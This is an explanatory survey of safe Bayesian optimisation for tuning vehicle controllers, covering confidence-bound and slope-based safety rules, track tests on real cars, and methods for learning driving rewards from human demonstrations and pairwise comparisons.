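### Constants in place of the proven β

One heuristic that voids SafeOpt's guarantee in practice is setting β to a constant, such as 2 or 3, or 4 in GoSafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation that used a proven β. The older formulas often gave bounds too wide to allow any exploration, and they required B, which nobody knew. Constants have worked well on real robots, but an engineer can't find a good one by trial and error, because the failed trials would be the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

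To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each. The model used the right kernel, and β was 2. On average, the true function went outside the confidence bounds at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which suggests that the bounds failed very often for some functions and rarely for others.

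Leaving the bounds isn't always dangerous, so the search itself was also run 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. In the table, performance is how far the search progressed from the safety limit (0%) toward the true maximum (100%).

| Method | Could not start | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
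| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proven β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proven β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Proven β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only search | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

In the paper's runs with β = 2, the search was unsafe in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, and about a seventh as often on average. In the runs with the proven β, δ was 0.01, so the search was supposed to be unsafe in at most 1% of runs on any function an engineer might have. With B = 2.5, the average was below 1%, but on the worst function the search was unsafe more than 13 times as often as the guarantee allows.

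Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with the proven formula Real-β-SafeOpt. It restores the guarantee if B, the assumed bound on the function's norm, is correct, but even then 30% of the searches never started. Setting B very high for safety makes this failure more common. They know of no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a value for B. For common kernels, the norm can be described as a kind of energy that is larger for functions that vary rapidly, but this description doesn't give a value for a particular car.

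The kernel can also be wrong. When the length scale was four times too long, unsafe trials reappeared even with the proven β. (The paper reports them in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function, which can't both be right.) A different type of kernel with the correct length scale barely changed the search's performance.

### Relying on a maximum slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation or LoSBO, keeps SafeOpt's original rule with a maximum slope L, but replaces the Gaussian process's lower bound with y − E, where y is the reading at x and E is a limit on the size of the noise. It certifies every point x′ for which

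y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

If both limits are correct, the true value at x is at least y − E and every trial is safe, with no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process still guides the choice of which safe point to measure, but the engineer can adjust β without affecting safety.

In the running example, with a slope of at most 1 and noise of at most 0.1, the reading of 0.8 certifies every point within

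(0.8 − 0.1 − 0) / 1 = 0.7

of x = 0. This is almost twice the 0.37 from the Gaussian process with β = 2, but the two rules don't assume the same things. According to the Gaussian process, f has a 16% chance of being below zero at x = 0.7. The noise limit is also too low for the Gaussian noise of the example, whose standard deviation is 0.1. About one reading in six would be too high by more than 0.1. Raising E to three standard deviations shrinks the distance to 0.5, and even then about one reading in 740 would be too high, since Gaussian noise has no maximum.

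Suppose that f really falls with a slope of 2 to the right of x = 0, and that the reading was 0.1 too high. Then f is 0.7 at x = 0, reaches zero at 0.35 and is −0.7 at the edge of the certified region, so half of the points the rule certified on that side are dangerous. The agent may well go straight to the edge, because that is where it is most uncertain. With the correct L = 2, the rule would have certified only points within 0.35. The Gaussian process's 0.37 would also have been slightly too far.

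LoSBO had no unsafe trials in the experiments and the best performance in the table. But the researchers calculated L from the true function, which an engineer wouldn't know, and added 10%. They also have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it fails on some unusual functions, although they found none. For problems with more settings, they offer a version that needs no grid and applies the upper-confidence rule inside the balls that the readings have shown to be safe. Menn and colleagues later extended the Lipschitz approach to several limits for their test car.

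### Tighter error bounds

Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, keep the norm limit B but waste less of it. The usual bound multiplies the whole standard deviation by β, although part of the uncertainty comes from missing data and part from noise. They calculate the noise's contribution to the prediction separately:

σ_w²(x) = σₙ² k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻² k(x)

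For Gaussian noise, the true function then lies within

B √(σ²(x) − σ_w²(x)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) σ_w(x)

of the prediction at x. B now multiplies only the uncertainty from missing data, and the noise term no longer contains the determinant, which grows with every reading. The table shows what the reading of 0.8 certifies under each rule, with δ = 0.01 where it applies.

| Rule | Certified distance from x = 0 |
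|---|---|
| Gaussian process, β = 2 | 0.37 |
| Proven β, B = 1 | 0.13 |
| Wiener kernel bound, B = 1 | 0.45 |
| Slope at most 1, noise at most 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Slope at most 1, noise at most 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Slope at most 2, noise at most 0.1 | 0.35 |

With this kernel, a norm of at most 1 implies a slope of at most 1, so the proven β rests on a stronger assumption about f than the slope rule does, yet it certifies less. One reason is that its bounds must hold simultaneously at all points and after every trial, even though the agent chooses each point in response to earlier noise. Molodchyk and colleagues' bound holds with probability 1 − δ at any one point. It doesn't yet cover data that the agent chooses as it goes, which they leave for future work. The increase from 0.13 to 0.45 therefore comes partly from a weaker guarantee. Their method also still requires B and a known safe action.

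### Estimating the norm from data

The agent cannot learn B during the search, because a finite set of readings can only show that the norm is at least some value. If the reading of 0.8 were exact, it would prove that the norm is at least 0.8, but f might have a much larger norm because of a cliff that nobody has measured yet.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate B using random functions. After each trial, their program generates 1,000 functions from the kernel's family that fit the readings so far. It calculates their norms, discards the functions with the largest norms (up to about 8% of the total), and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network makes a separate estimate that can only raise B. As readings accumulate, the random functions resemble f more closely and the estimate gets tighter.

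The estimate was too low for two of the 200 simulated functions in a test. With the paper's settings, the theorem behind it guarantees, at 99% confidence, only an 89% probability (0.9 × 0.99) that a search will be safe. It also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, which replaces the guess about B with a guess about what typical functions look like. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to such a distribution in practice, and that their method in effect puts a prior on f.

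They also estimate separate norms for small regions around the readings. The steepest changes often lie in the unsafe area, and a single norm for the whole space must account for them. For example, if a system multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step, the error slowly shrinks, but at 1.0001 it grows without limit. Local norms let the agent explore the safe area less cautiously, and the program can use a finer grid in each region.

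In six simulated control tasks, including one with a walking robot that had eight settings, the method improved performance without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt crashed a simulated lunar lander when given a low guess for B, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when given a high one. On a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, the method tuned two numbers in 30 safe trials. Researchers are still working on how to estimate B, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

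### Sampling the noise, or the whole function

The assumption behind R fails for sensors that occasionally produce huge errors. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only that a computer can draw samples from the noise distribution, which may be heavy-tailed and may depend on the setting. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many samples and uses the largest error as the bound. With only one function to learn, it needs 508 samples for the first trial and 1,104 for the twentieth, for 99% confidence that the bound covers 99% of errors on every trial.

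The noise part of β then includes all these bounds, combined as √(ε₁² + … + εₜ²). This grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, as if every reading so far might have been about as wrong as possible. The method solves only the noise problem, because it still requires a known norm. Its robot test used a simulated arm.

A third paper from the same group, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), uses neither the norm nor the slope. Instead, the engineer supplies a procedure for generating plausible functions. The program draws many of these functions, adjusts each to fit the readings, and takes the lowest and highest values at every point as the confidence bounds. The functions may have sudden jumps, which smooth kernels and slope limits rule out.

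For one function on a grid of 100 points, the basic version needs about 2,300 samples for 99% confidence that the bounds have a 90% chance of containing the whole function. The paper also gives a version that may need fewer. The guarantee holds only if the real function is like another draw from the recipe, after the same adjustment to the data. It therefore describes how often the bounds hold across the functions that the recipe produces, and does not ensure that they hold for the least favourable one. In 20 trials on the real pendulum, the algorithm never broke a limit.

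### Allowing some violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, assume nothing about the safety function. In exchange, they allow a chosen fraction α of the trials to be unsafe. Their algorithm keeps a running score:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(eₜ − α₀)

Here eₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and α₀ is a target slightly below α. The algorithm sets β so that the confidence bounds would contain a fraction Δ of a Gaussian distribution. If Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the agent must return to a starting point known to be safe.

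In a run of 50 trials with α = 0.3, η = 2 and Δ starting at zero, the score after one unsafe trial is 1.45, so the agent goes back to the start. If the following trials are safe, β drops to 1.64, then 0.45, then 0. At β = 0, the agent accepts any point whose predicted value is above the limit, with no margin. The method responds to violations after they happen, and the agent takes risks again once its record is good enough.

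Zhang and colleagues tested this with a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt was given the norm calculated for the correct kernel, but more than 30% of its trials were unsafe for much of the search. The new algorithm kept its share of unsafe trials below 30% throughout and came closer to the maximum. When the readings are noisy, it also needs a bound on how often large errors occur, and it counts a trial as unsafe unless the reading clears the safety threshold by a margin.

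A 30% limit on the rate of unsafe trials would allow 15 out of 50, which is fine for film recommendations but not for a car that may leave the track. The rate also does not distinguish a slight violation from a disaster. Without assumptions, the only way to guarantee no violations is never to leave the starting point.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, extend the method to limits that nobody can observe, even after the trial. A new drug may have to work at least as well as the standard treatment would have worked for the same patient, but the patient receives only one of them. They train a model on earlier data to predict the missing outcome, then use separate data to see how far such predictions fall short. Adding a suitable margin gives an upper bound U that the missing outcome exceeds with a probability of at most ε. The new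 treatment's outcome Y passes if

Y − U + ω ≥ 0

where ω is the loss that the researchers will tolerate. Some violations will go unnoticed because U was too low, so the algorithm aims for a stricter rate:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, α′ is 4%. If the limit involves four such estimates, α′ falls to about 1%. The proof assumes that the earlier cases, reweighted if necessary, resemble the new ones. If the weights are wrong, the guarantee weakens. In tests on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, the algorithm was cautious, counting more violations than actually occurred. When few violations were tolerated, it often fell back on the standard policy. Avery and colleagues add that controlling the rate of violations isn't enough for most high-risk uses.

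### What an engineer can check beforehand

The assumption that the starting point is safe is the easiest to check, because there is usually a controller that already works. Engineers can also study the noise there by repeating the same trial, but this takes many trials. If none of 30 laps has an error above E, up to 9.5% of future laps could still have one, at 95% confidence. The noise may also be worse at untried settings.

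An engineer can at least interpret the slope limit L, and may be able to work it out from physics or a simulator. Safe readings can show that the limit is too low. For example, if noise is at most 0.1, readings of 0.8 at x = 0 and 0.3 at x = 0.2 are impossible under a slope limit of 1. But no number of safe readings can confirm the limit, since the function may get steeper just past the last one. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during a search with hard limits because the trials needed for the estimate would also have to be safe.

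The norm has the same weakness, has no physical meaning, and changes with the length scale. A probability distribution over functions is somewhat better, because an engineer can plot a few dozen samples and see whether any fall as suddenly as the real system might. These plots can expose a bad distribution, but they can't show that the real function behaves like a typical sample.

If L, the assumed limit on how steeply performance can change between settings, is too low, the agent may certify a dangerous setting as safe and then try it. Doubling L halves each step, so the car needs more laps. For a car on a test track, a high L seems the most defensible choice, provided that the noise has a believable maximum and the performance has no sudden jumps.

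## Tuning the controllers of real vehicles

A path-following controller sets the steering angle based on the car's distance from its planned path and the difference between its heading and the path's direction. The simplest designs multiply each of these errors by a number, called a gain, and add the results. Low gains make the car run wide in bends and return slowly to the path, while high gains make it overcorrect and swing from side to side. The best gains depend on the car's wheels, dampers and drivetrain, so engineers have to retune the controller for each new car model.

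Tuning can be treated as a search in which each point x is a list of gains. One lap gives a noisy measurement of the objective f, usually the negative of a tracking error, and of each safety function g. The search doesn't require the controller's formula, so it works even on proprietary software. But the engineer still has to choose the range of each gain, the manoeuvre to drive and the formula for the score.

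### A road car with two safety limits

Menn and colleagues' test car was an Opel Astra estate, which drove laps of a closed course with two straights and two bends, at about 55 km/h on the straights. Menn and colleagues scored each lap by

f = −[average of (|e| + |ψ|) + largest |e|]

where e is the distance from the path in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. Adding metres to radians makes a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) count as much as 10 centimetres. The last term penalises a setting that follows the path well everywhere except in one bend.

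The two safety functions limited distance from the path to 2 metres and turning after the artificial disturbance to 0.2 radians per second. The algorithm, MCLoSBO, extends LoSBO's slope rule to several limits, each with its own maximum slope and noise bound. A setting is safe to try once it has a certificate for every limit, and the certificates may come from different laps. Among the safe settings, MCLoSBO identifies possible maximisers and expanders, as SafeOpt does, and tries the one where the objective or either safety function is most uncertain.

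As in LoSBO, the Gaussian process affects only this choice, so the program can re-estimate the length scales during the search without changing which settings count as safe. Menn and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which re-estimating them with SafeOpt-MC led to violations.

Stopping the car after every lap would waste time, so the algorithm can choose the next setting while the car is still driving with the current one. To do this, it uses the predicted value as the result of the current lap, which reduces the variance as much as a real measurement would. It still computes the safe set from completed laps only.

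### Choosing the slopes and the noise bounds

The researchers scaled each gain to range from 0 to 1. They estimated the maximum slopes for the simulations from a grid of settings and their knowledge of the controller, and those for the car from expert knowledge and what they had learned in simulation.

| Search | Maximum slope, distance from path | Maximum slope, rate of turn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 3 |
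| Car, one gain | 4 | 1.5 |
| Car, three gains | 10 | 1.5 |

A slope limit of 10 means that moving one gain by a tenth of its range can change the largest distance from the path by at most 1 metre. The real car's slope limit for the rate of turn was half the simulated car's, which allows steps twice as long. The paper doesn't explain why the real car should be less sensitive. A grid can also miss a steep stretch between its points.

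The paper lists a noise bound of 0.1 for both limits without explaining the choice. If a lap's largest error is 0.5 metres, the distance limit then certifies settings up to (2 − 0.5 − 0.1)/10 = 0.14 away. For the rate of turn, the bound is very cautious. It is half the limit, so a lap can certify new settings only if the car turned at less than 0.1 radians per second. The distance bound is much less cautious, since it is no more than one standard deviation of the noise that the paper's Gaussian process assumes.

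### Results in simulation and on the track

Menn and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm 100 times in simulation with one, two and three gains. Neither MCLoSBO nor SafeOpt-MC broke a limit, so neither was safer in this comparison. With one gain, the two performed almost equally well. With two or three, MCLoSBO did significantly better than SafeOpt-MC when it chose settings a lap ahead, but only about as well when it waited for each result. The improvement therefore seems to come from choosing ahead rather than from the slope rule.

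Two searches tuned the controller on the real car without breaking a limit. The first tuned one gain from a cautious starting value. After 15 trials, its best setting scored 70% better than the starting value and lay close to the edge of the safe set, which the search had explored almost completely. The second tuned all three gains, starting from a reasonable setting found in the first, and improved the score by about 28% in 13 trials.

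These percentages depend on the starting points. The first setting was deliberately conservative, so an engineer could probably have gained part of the 70% by hand. The paper doesn't compare the result with an expert's tuning of the same car.

During the tests, communication faults gave the optimiser some wrong readings. Menn and colleagues later recovered the true values from the logs and took the outcome as a sign of robustness. However, a wrong reading can be off by more than the noise bound, and then the guarantee no longer applies. There were also only 28 trials, which would rule out only violation rates above about 10% at 95% confidence, even if the trials were independent and equally risky.

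### A race car with the wrong prior

The best settings for a race car lie close to the limit of grip. *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (Wischnewski, 2023) includes a 2019 study that used SafeOpt on DevBot 2.0, a full-size electric race car. The study tuned a single factor that scales the trajectory planner's acceleration limits. A higher factor gives a faster lap, so the search only had to find the highest safe factor and didn't need lap times, which other cars on the track would affect.

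The three safety functions were the distance from the path, the slip of the wheels, and a measure of how much more the front tyres were sliding sideways than the rear ones. From manual driving, the team believed that factors below 1.0 were not dangerous. They built this belief into the Gaussian process as a prior mean for each safety function. For wheel slip, with a limit of 10%, it was

10 exp(5.5(θ − 1)) percent

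where θ is the factor. At θ = 0.83 this predicts a slip of only 3.9%. But on the Monteblanco circuit in Spain, the slip limit stopped the search at 0.83, and some of the 14 laps exceeded it. Wischnewski attributes the unsafe laps to a mismatch between the prior function and the real car, while Stenger and colleagues attribute them to wrongly set hyperparameters, the numbers such as length scales that define a Gaussian process. In both accounts the algorithm trusted a model that was wrong about the car.

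The violations seem to have been harmless. The safety driver noticed no instability, the data showed none, and the 10% limit was probably too strict. Manual tuning had given a factor of 0.9. Since cornering speed rises with the square root of the available acceleration, stopping at 0.83 would reduce speed in bends by about 4%.

In simulation, the method adapted to faulty brakes. With the brakes miscalibrated by 30%, the median factor after 50 laps was 0.90, compared with 0.94 for a normal car.

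### When the conditions change

A setting that works on a dry track may be poor in the rain. One could restart the search whenever conditions change, but this wastes everything learned so far. Fröhlich, Küttel and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning and Contextual Controller Tuning for Autonomous Racing*, instead added a description of the conditions, called the context, to the Gaussian process. The kernel becomes a product:

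k = (similarity of the settings) × (similarity of the contexts)

They tested this on 1:28 scale race cars over more than 2,000 laps. Their controller plans a short distance ahead, trading off progress along the track against distance from its planned line. They tuned the two weights in this trade-off. After each lap, the system compared the car's motion with a standard physical model and summarised the differences in four numbers, which served as the context. They used two different cars, each with and without an extra 40 grams, about 30% of the car's weight.

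The best weights differed in all four conditions. When the search could use data from the other conditions, even its first choice of weights was good, whereas a search from scratch began with slow laps. Aggressive weights combined with a learned model of the car's motion cut more than a second from the lap time, but with the standard model alone the car repeatedly crashed into the boundary and could not recover.

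The search had no safety limit. It minimised the lap time plus a penalty on the average distance from the centre line, which discourages cutting corners but doesn't prevent a crash. For one of the cars, Fröhlich and colleagues had to narrow the range of weights because some weights made it crash and others made it stop.

Other researchers have combined safe search with contexts by calculating a separate safe set for the current context. In the running example, little evidence of safety then carries over from a dry road to a wet one. Suppose the agent measured 0.8 at x = 0 on the dry road and the wet road has a context similarity of 0.61. On the wet road, the estimate for x = 0 is 0.48 ± 0.80, the same as for a setting one length scale away on the dry road. With β = 2 the lower bound is far below zero, so even the tested setting is no longer certified. Certifying it would require a similarity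 of at least 0.934. Fröhlich and colleagues' context also comes from the previous lap, so the first lap in the rain would still use the dry-road weights.

### Penalising instability instead of preventing it

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller*, tuned four gains on a three-wheeled robot at Honda's test course. The gains affect one another strongly, and earlier manual tuning had taken about 40 trials. The robot drove at 2 m/s, slow enough that losing control was acceptable. If it became unstable partway round, the search added a penalty to the cost:

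7,000 × (1 − fraction of the lap completed)

A failure halfway round thus adds 3,500 to the cost, while the total for a good lap is about 2,000. The search began with the manual setting and 14 others, then used expected improvement to choose 17 more. The first of these 17 became unstable almost immediately, and instability remained frequent for the next eight trials. The costs then fell, and the best lap was the 31st of 32.

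| | Manual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2,076 | 1,888 |
| Mean distance from path | 0.424 m | 0.415 m |
| Largest distance from path | 1.130 m | 0.927 m |
| Mean heading error | 2.59° | 2.67° |
| Largest heading error | 18.8° | 17.4° |

The cost fell by 9%, but the mean distance from the path fell by only 2%. The formula for the cost may explain this, because as written it divides the sum of a lap's errors by the median error, apparently of the same lap. Doubling every error would then leave the cost unchanged, so the search would have rewarded consistent errors more than small ones. The 18% drop in the largest distance from the path is a real benefit if it is repeatable, but Zheng and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest of 32 noisy costs and didn't report repeated laps at that setting. Stenger and colleagues recommend choosing the tested setting with the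 best predicted value, because the best measured value may be due to noise.

The best gains were also fairly close to the manual ones. The search started with those manual gains, so its 32 laps built on the 40 manual trials. Zheng and colleagues plan to add a safe region in future work.

### Letting a passenger compare two drives

Comfort is even harder to score. Low acceleration and gentle steering both help, but there is no agreed formula for combining them, and an engineer who invents one may end up tuning the formula instead of the controller. In preference-based tuning, a person rides with two different controller settings and says which ride was better. People generally find this easier than scoring each ride.

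The search assumes that the person has a hidden score for each setting and uses their answers to look for the maximum. Suppose a passenger prefers a gain of 0.4 to both 0.2 and 0.8. The hidden score must be higher at 0.4 than at the other two, although the answers don't show by how much. A smooth curve that fits this order has a peak somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the next drive might test 0.5 against 0.4.

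GLISp, which Bemporad and Piga published in 2019, represents the hidden score as a sum of smooth bumps centred on the settings tried so far. In 2021, Mengjia Zhu and colleagues used it to tune a lane-keeping and obstacle-avoidance controller that plans ahead by minimising a weighted cost. They used a person's choices between drives instead of a formula for good driving. Other methods use a Gaussian process for the hidden score and allow for inconsistent answers. Stenger and colleagues know of no comparison between GLISp and the more recent of these methods.

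Each comparison requires a person's attention and gives only a yes-or-no answer, so this kind of tuning suits a small number of settings. It also doesn't measure safety. A passenger may prefer a smooth drive that passes dangerously close to a parked car, and both drives in a comparison may be unsafe. The search would still need measured limits like those on the Opel.

### How common these methods are

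Safe methods are still a small part of the field. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, all published by 2025, 57 used Bayesian optimisation without extensions. Their tables list 16 studies with safe exploration, 9 with contexts and 3 with human preferences. The Opel study appears in the text but not in these tables. They class only five studies as automotive, and of those only Wischnewski's also appears under safe exploration.

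The great majority of studies tuned fewer than ten settings, while simulation studies of high-dimensional search often tune more than a hundred. Most of the safe studies fixed the Gaussian process's hyperparameters in advance and set β to a conventional value. Stenger and colleagues say that researchers still need to show, outside small laboratory demonstrations, how an engineer can determine these values before the search begins.

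It is also hard to say which method is best, because researchers usually test on their own machine and task. Controller tuning has few realistic public benchmarks and few careful comparisons with alternatives such as reinforcement learning with a learned model of the machine. Stenger and colleagues have started a public collection with 34 variants of two standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling the levels in connected water tanks, but neither problem resembles driving.

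In their cart and pole example, they ran each method 20 times, with 40 trials per run. Three common acquisition functions reached median costs between 4,310 and 4,357, with no statistically significant differences between them. Spreading the trials evenly over the allowed range gave 4,647, only about 8% worse than the best. Evenly spread trials are therefore a useful baseline for studies like the one by Zheng and colleagues, who compared their search only with manual tuning.

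### From a test track to the open road

The Opel tests make a good case for tuning a new car on a closed track and locking its settings before it goes on the road, but not for letting it experiment in traffic. A 2-metre limit on error makes sense on a test track, but in a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide crosses the line when it is 0.85 metres off centre. With a 0.85-metre limit, a lap whose largest error was 0.5 metres would certify as safe only settings within 0.025 of those tested, instead of 0.14, so each step would be less than a fifth as long.

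A lap is also a short, repeatable test. On the road, the same controller has to handle different bends, speeds, loads and surfaces, which a certificate from the track doesn't cover. Over thousands of kilometres, its largest error will probably exceed the largest error in a two-minute lap. None of the four vehicle studies reports testing its tuned controller on a second track, which would be a simple way to check how well the settings transfer.

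## Learning a driving reward from people

A passenger who compares two settings of a steering controller helps to find one good setting for that car. A reward function has wider uses because it can also score manoeuvres that nobody has ridden through, such as braking or changing lanes in traffic new to the car. But researchers who write a reward function by hand usually get it wrong.

### Faults in hand-written rewards

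Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the publications, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

A collision penalty is easy to set too low. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 points for a collision. Crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 5 − 4 = 1, which is better than the 0 points for staying parked. A penalty of 100 would correct the order but would still allow far too much risk. With a penalty of C points, driving scores better than staying parked whenever the car averages more than C kilometres between collisions, so with a penalty of 100, a car that crashes every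 101 kilometres would still score better than a parked one.

Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even distance for the nine rewards and compared it with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still break even. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game. One defence of small penalties is that a program still learning to drive may end up never moving if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

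Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded driving habits rather than outcomes, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over for an unpredictable pedestrian. Even outcomes are hard to score. If progress means the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start.

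Designers usually guess the weights. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and roads used for tuning. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. This is easier for deaths, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, than for a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. Three years after that proposal, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design. It adds that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

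### Demonstrations, comparisons and stated rewards

Researchers who learn a reward from people usually assume that it is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, each φ measures something about it, such as its average speed, and the weights w are unknown. Bayes' rule turns a prior over the weights into a posterior:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) P(w)

The likelihood, P(data | w), is the probability that a person with weights w would have produced the data. Its formula depends on what the person did.

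If the data are recordings of people driving, the task is to find a reward that would explain their driving, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Nobody drives perfectly, so a common likelihood makes better trajectories exponentially more probable:

P(ξ | w) = exp(R(ξ)) / (sum of exp(R(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′)

Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula in 2008 from a maximum-entropy argument. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average speed, average gap and so on. The formula gives the most random of them, and choosing it means assuming the least about everything else. Their method returns a single best set of weights. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, keeps the whole posterior over rewards, which shows how many other rewards explain the driving almost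 as well. Its likelihood scores each action by the total reward that could follow from it.

A drawback of demonstrations is that people may not want an autonomous car to drive as they do. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer a car that drives more timidly than they do themselves.

People can judge driving that they wouldn't or couldn't do themselves, so another option is to have them compare two trajectories, as in controller tuning. The usual likelihood for the answer is the Bradley–Terry model:

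P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If two trajectories have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The person chooses a trajectory that is better by one point 73% of the time, and one that is better by three points 95% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to every trajectory's reward would not change these probabilities.

A hand-written reward also contains information, even if it has faults. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the designer's stated weights w̃ as evidence about the true weights w. The designer presumably chose w̃ because it led to good driving in the situations that the designer had in mind, so

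P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the true reward, under w, of the driving that w̃ produces in those situations)

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Suppose the designer considered only dry roads and gave ice a weight of zero. Read literally, the stated reward means that ice doesn't matter. But no dry road has any ice on it, so every possible true weight for ice explains the designer's choice equally well, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The car should then treat the cost of ice as unknown.

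### One comparison, worked through

Take two candidate rewards for motorway driving. Speed counts in steps of 10 km/h above 100 km/h, and the gap to the car ahead counts in seconds. The speed reward gives 2 points per step of speed and 1 point per second of gap. The gap reward gives 1 point per step and 3 points per second. A passenger compares two drives:

| | Drive A: 120 km/h, 1-second gap | Drive B: 110 km/h, 2-second gap |
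|---|---|---|
| Speed reward | 5 | 4 |
| Gap reward | 5 | 7 |

The passenger prefers drive B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this answer has a probability of 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 if the speed reward is right and 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 if the gap reward is right. With equal priors,

P(gap reward | answer) = (0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.77

One answer raised the probability of the gap reward from 50% to 77%. A second, independent answer in favour of drive B would raise it to 91%, while one in favour of drive A would lower it to 35%.

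These numbers depend on the assumed reliability of people's answers. If the same point differences had half as much influence on what people choose, the first answer would move the probability to 66% instead of 77%.

### Choosing which question to ask

The answer to a question with two options gives at most one bit of information. Telling apart 10,000 candidate rewards, such as ten possible weights for each of four features, therefore takes at least 14 answers, even from someone who never makes a mistake. Many random questions reveal almost nothing, so choosing questions carefully can reduce the number needed.

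Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a rule called volume removal. After an answer, each candidate reward keeps a share of its probability equal to the likelihood of that answer, and loses the rest. The rule picks the question with the largest expected loss over all candidates, which for two options is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the predicted probabilities of the two answers. In a driving simulator, this led to the right reward faster than questions chosen without such a rule. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a limit on how many rounds the method needs, and tested it with real people.

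The expected loss is largest when the two answers are equally likely, as they always are when the two drives are identical. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that this useless comparison is an optimal choice under volume removal. They explain that the rule works in practice only because the search usually stops at a different question that beats only similar questions.

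They recommend choosing questions by information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

where H is entropy, as in max-value entropy search. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is low when the person would be sure of the answer, whatever their weights. For two identical drives, the person can only guess, so the terms cancel. With the two candidate rewards from the example and equal priors, the rules score three questions as follows:

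| Question | Volume removal | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 0.5000 | 0.00 |
| 120 km/h with a 1-second gap, or 110 km/h with 2 seconds | 0.4888 | 0.30 |
| 130 km/h with a 1-second gap, or 100 km/h with 3 seconds | 0.4996 | 0.80 |

Volume removal puts the useless question first. Information gain chooses the starkest contrast, which is also the easiest question to answer.

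Both rules choose one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of possible questions, a sequence chosen this way by information gain provides at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it is three times as long. Their stopping rule subtracts a penalty for the person's time from each question's information gain and stops when no question has a positive score.

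### How many questions it takes

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules, volume removal and information gain, on 100 random rewards in each of four simulated tasks, including a car driving near another vehicle. Information gain learned the weights significantly faster in all four. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions it chose, especially early on. Allowing the answer "about equal" helped volume removal, because it stops a pair of identical drives from being the best choice, but information gain was still faster.

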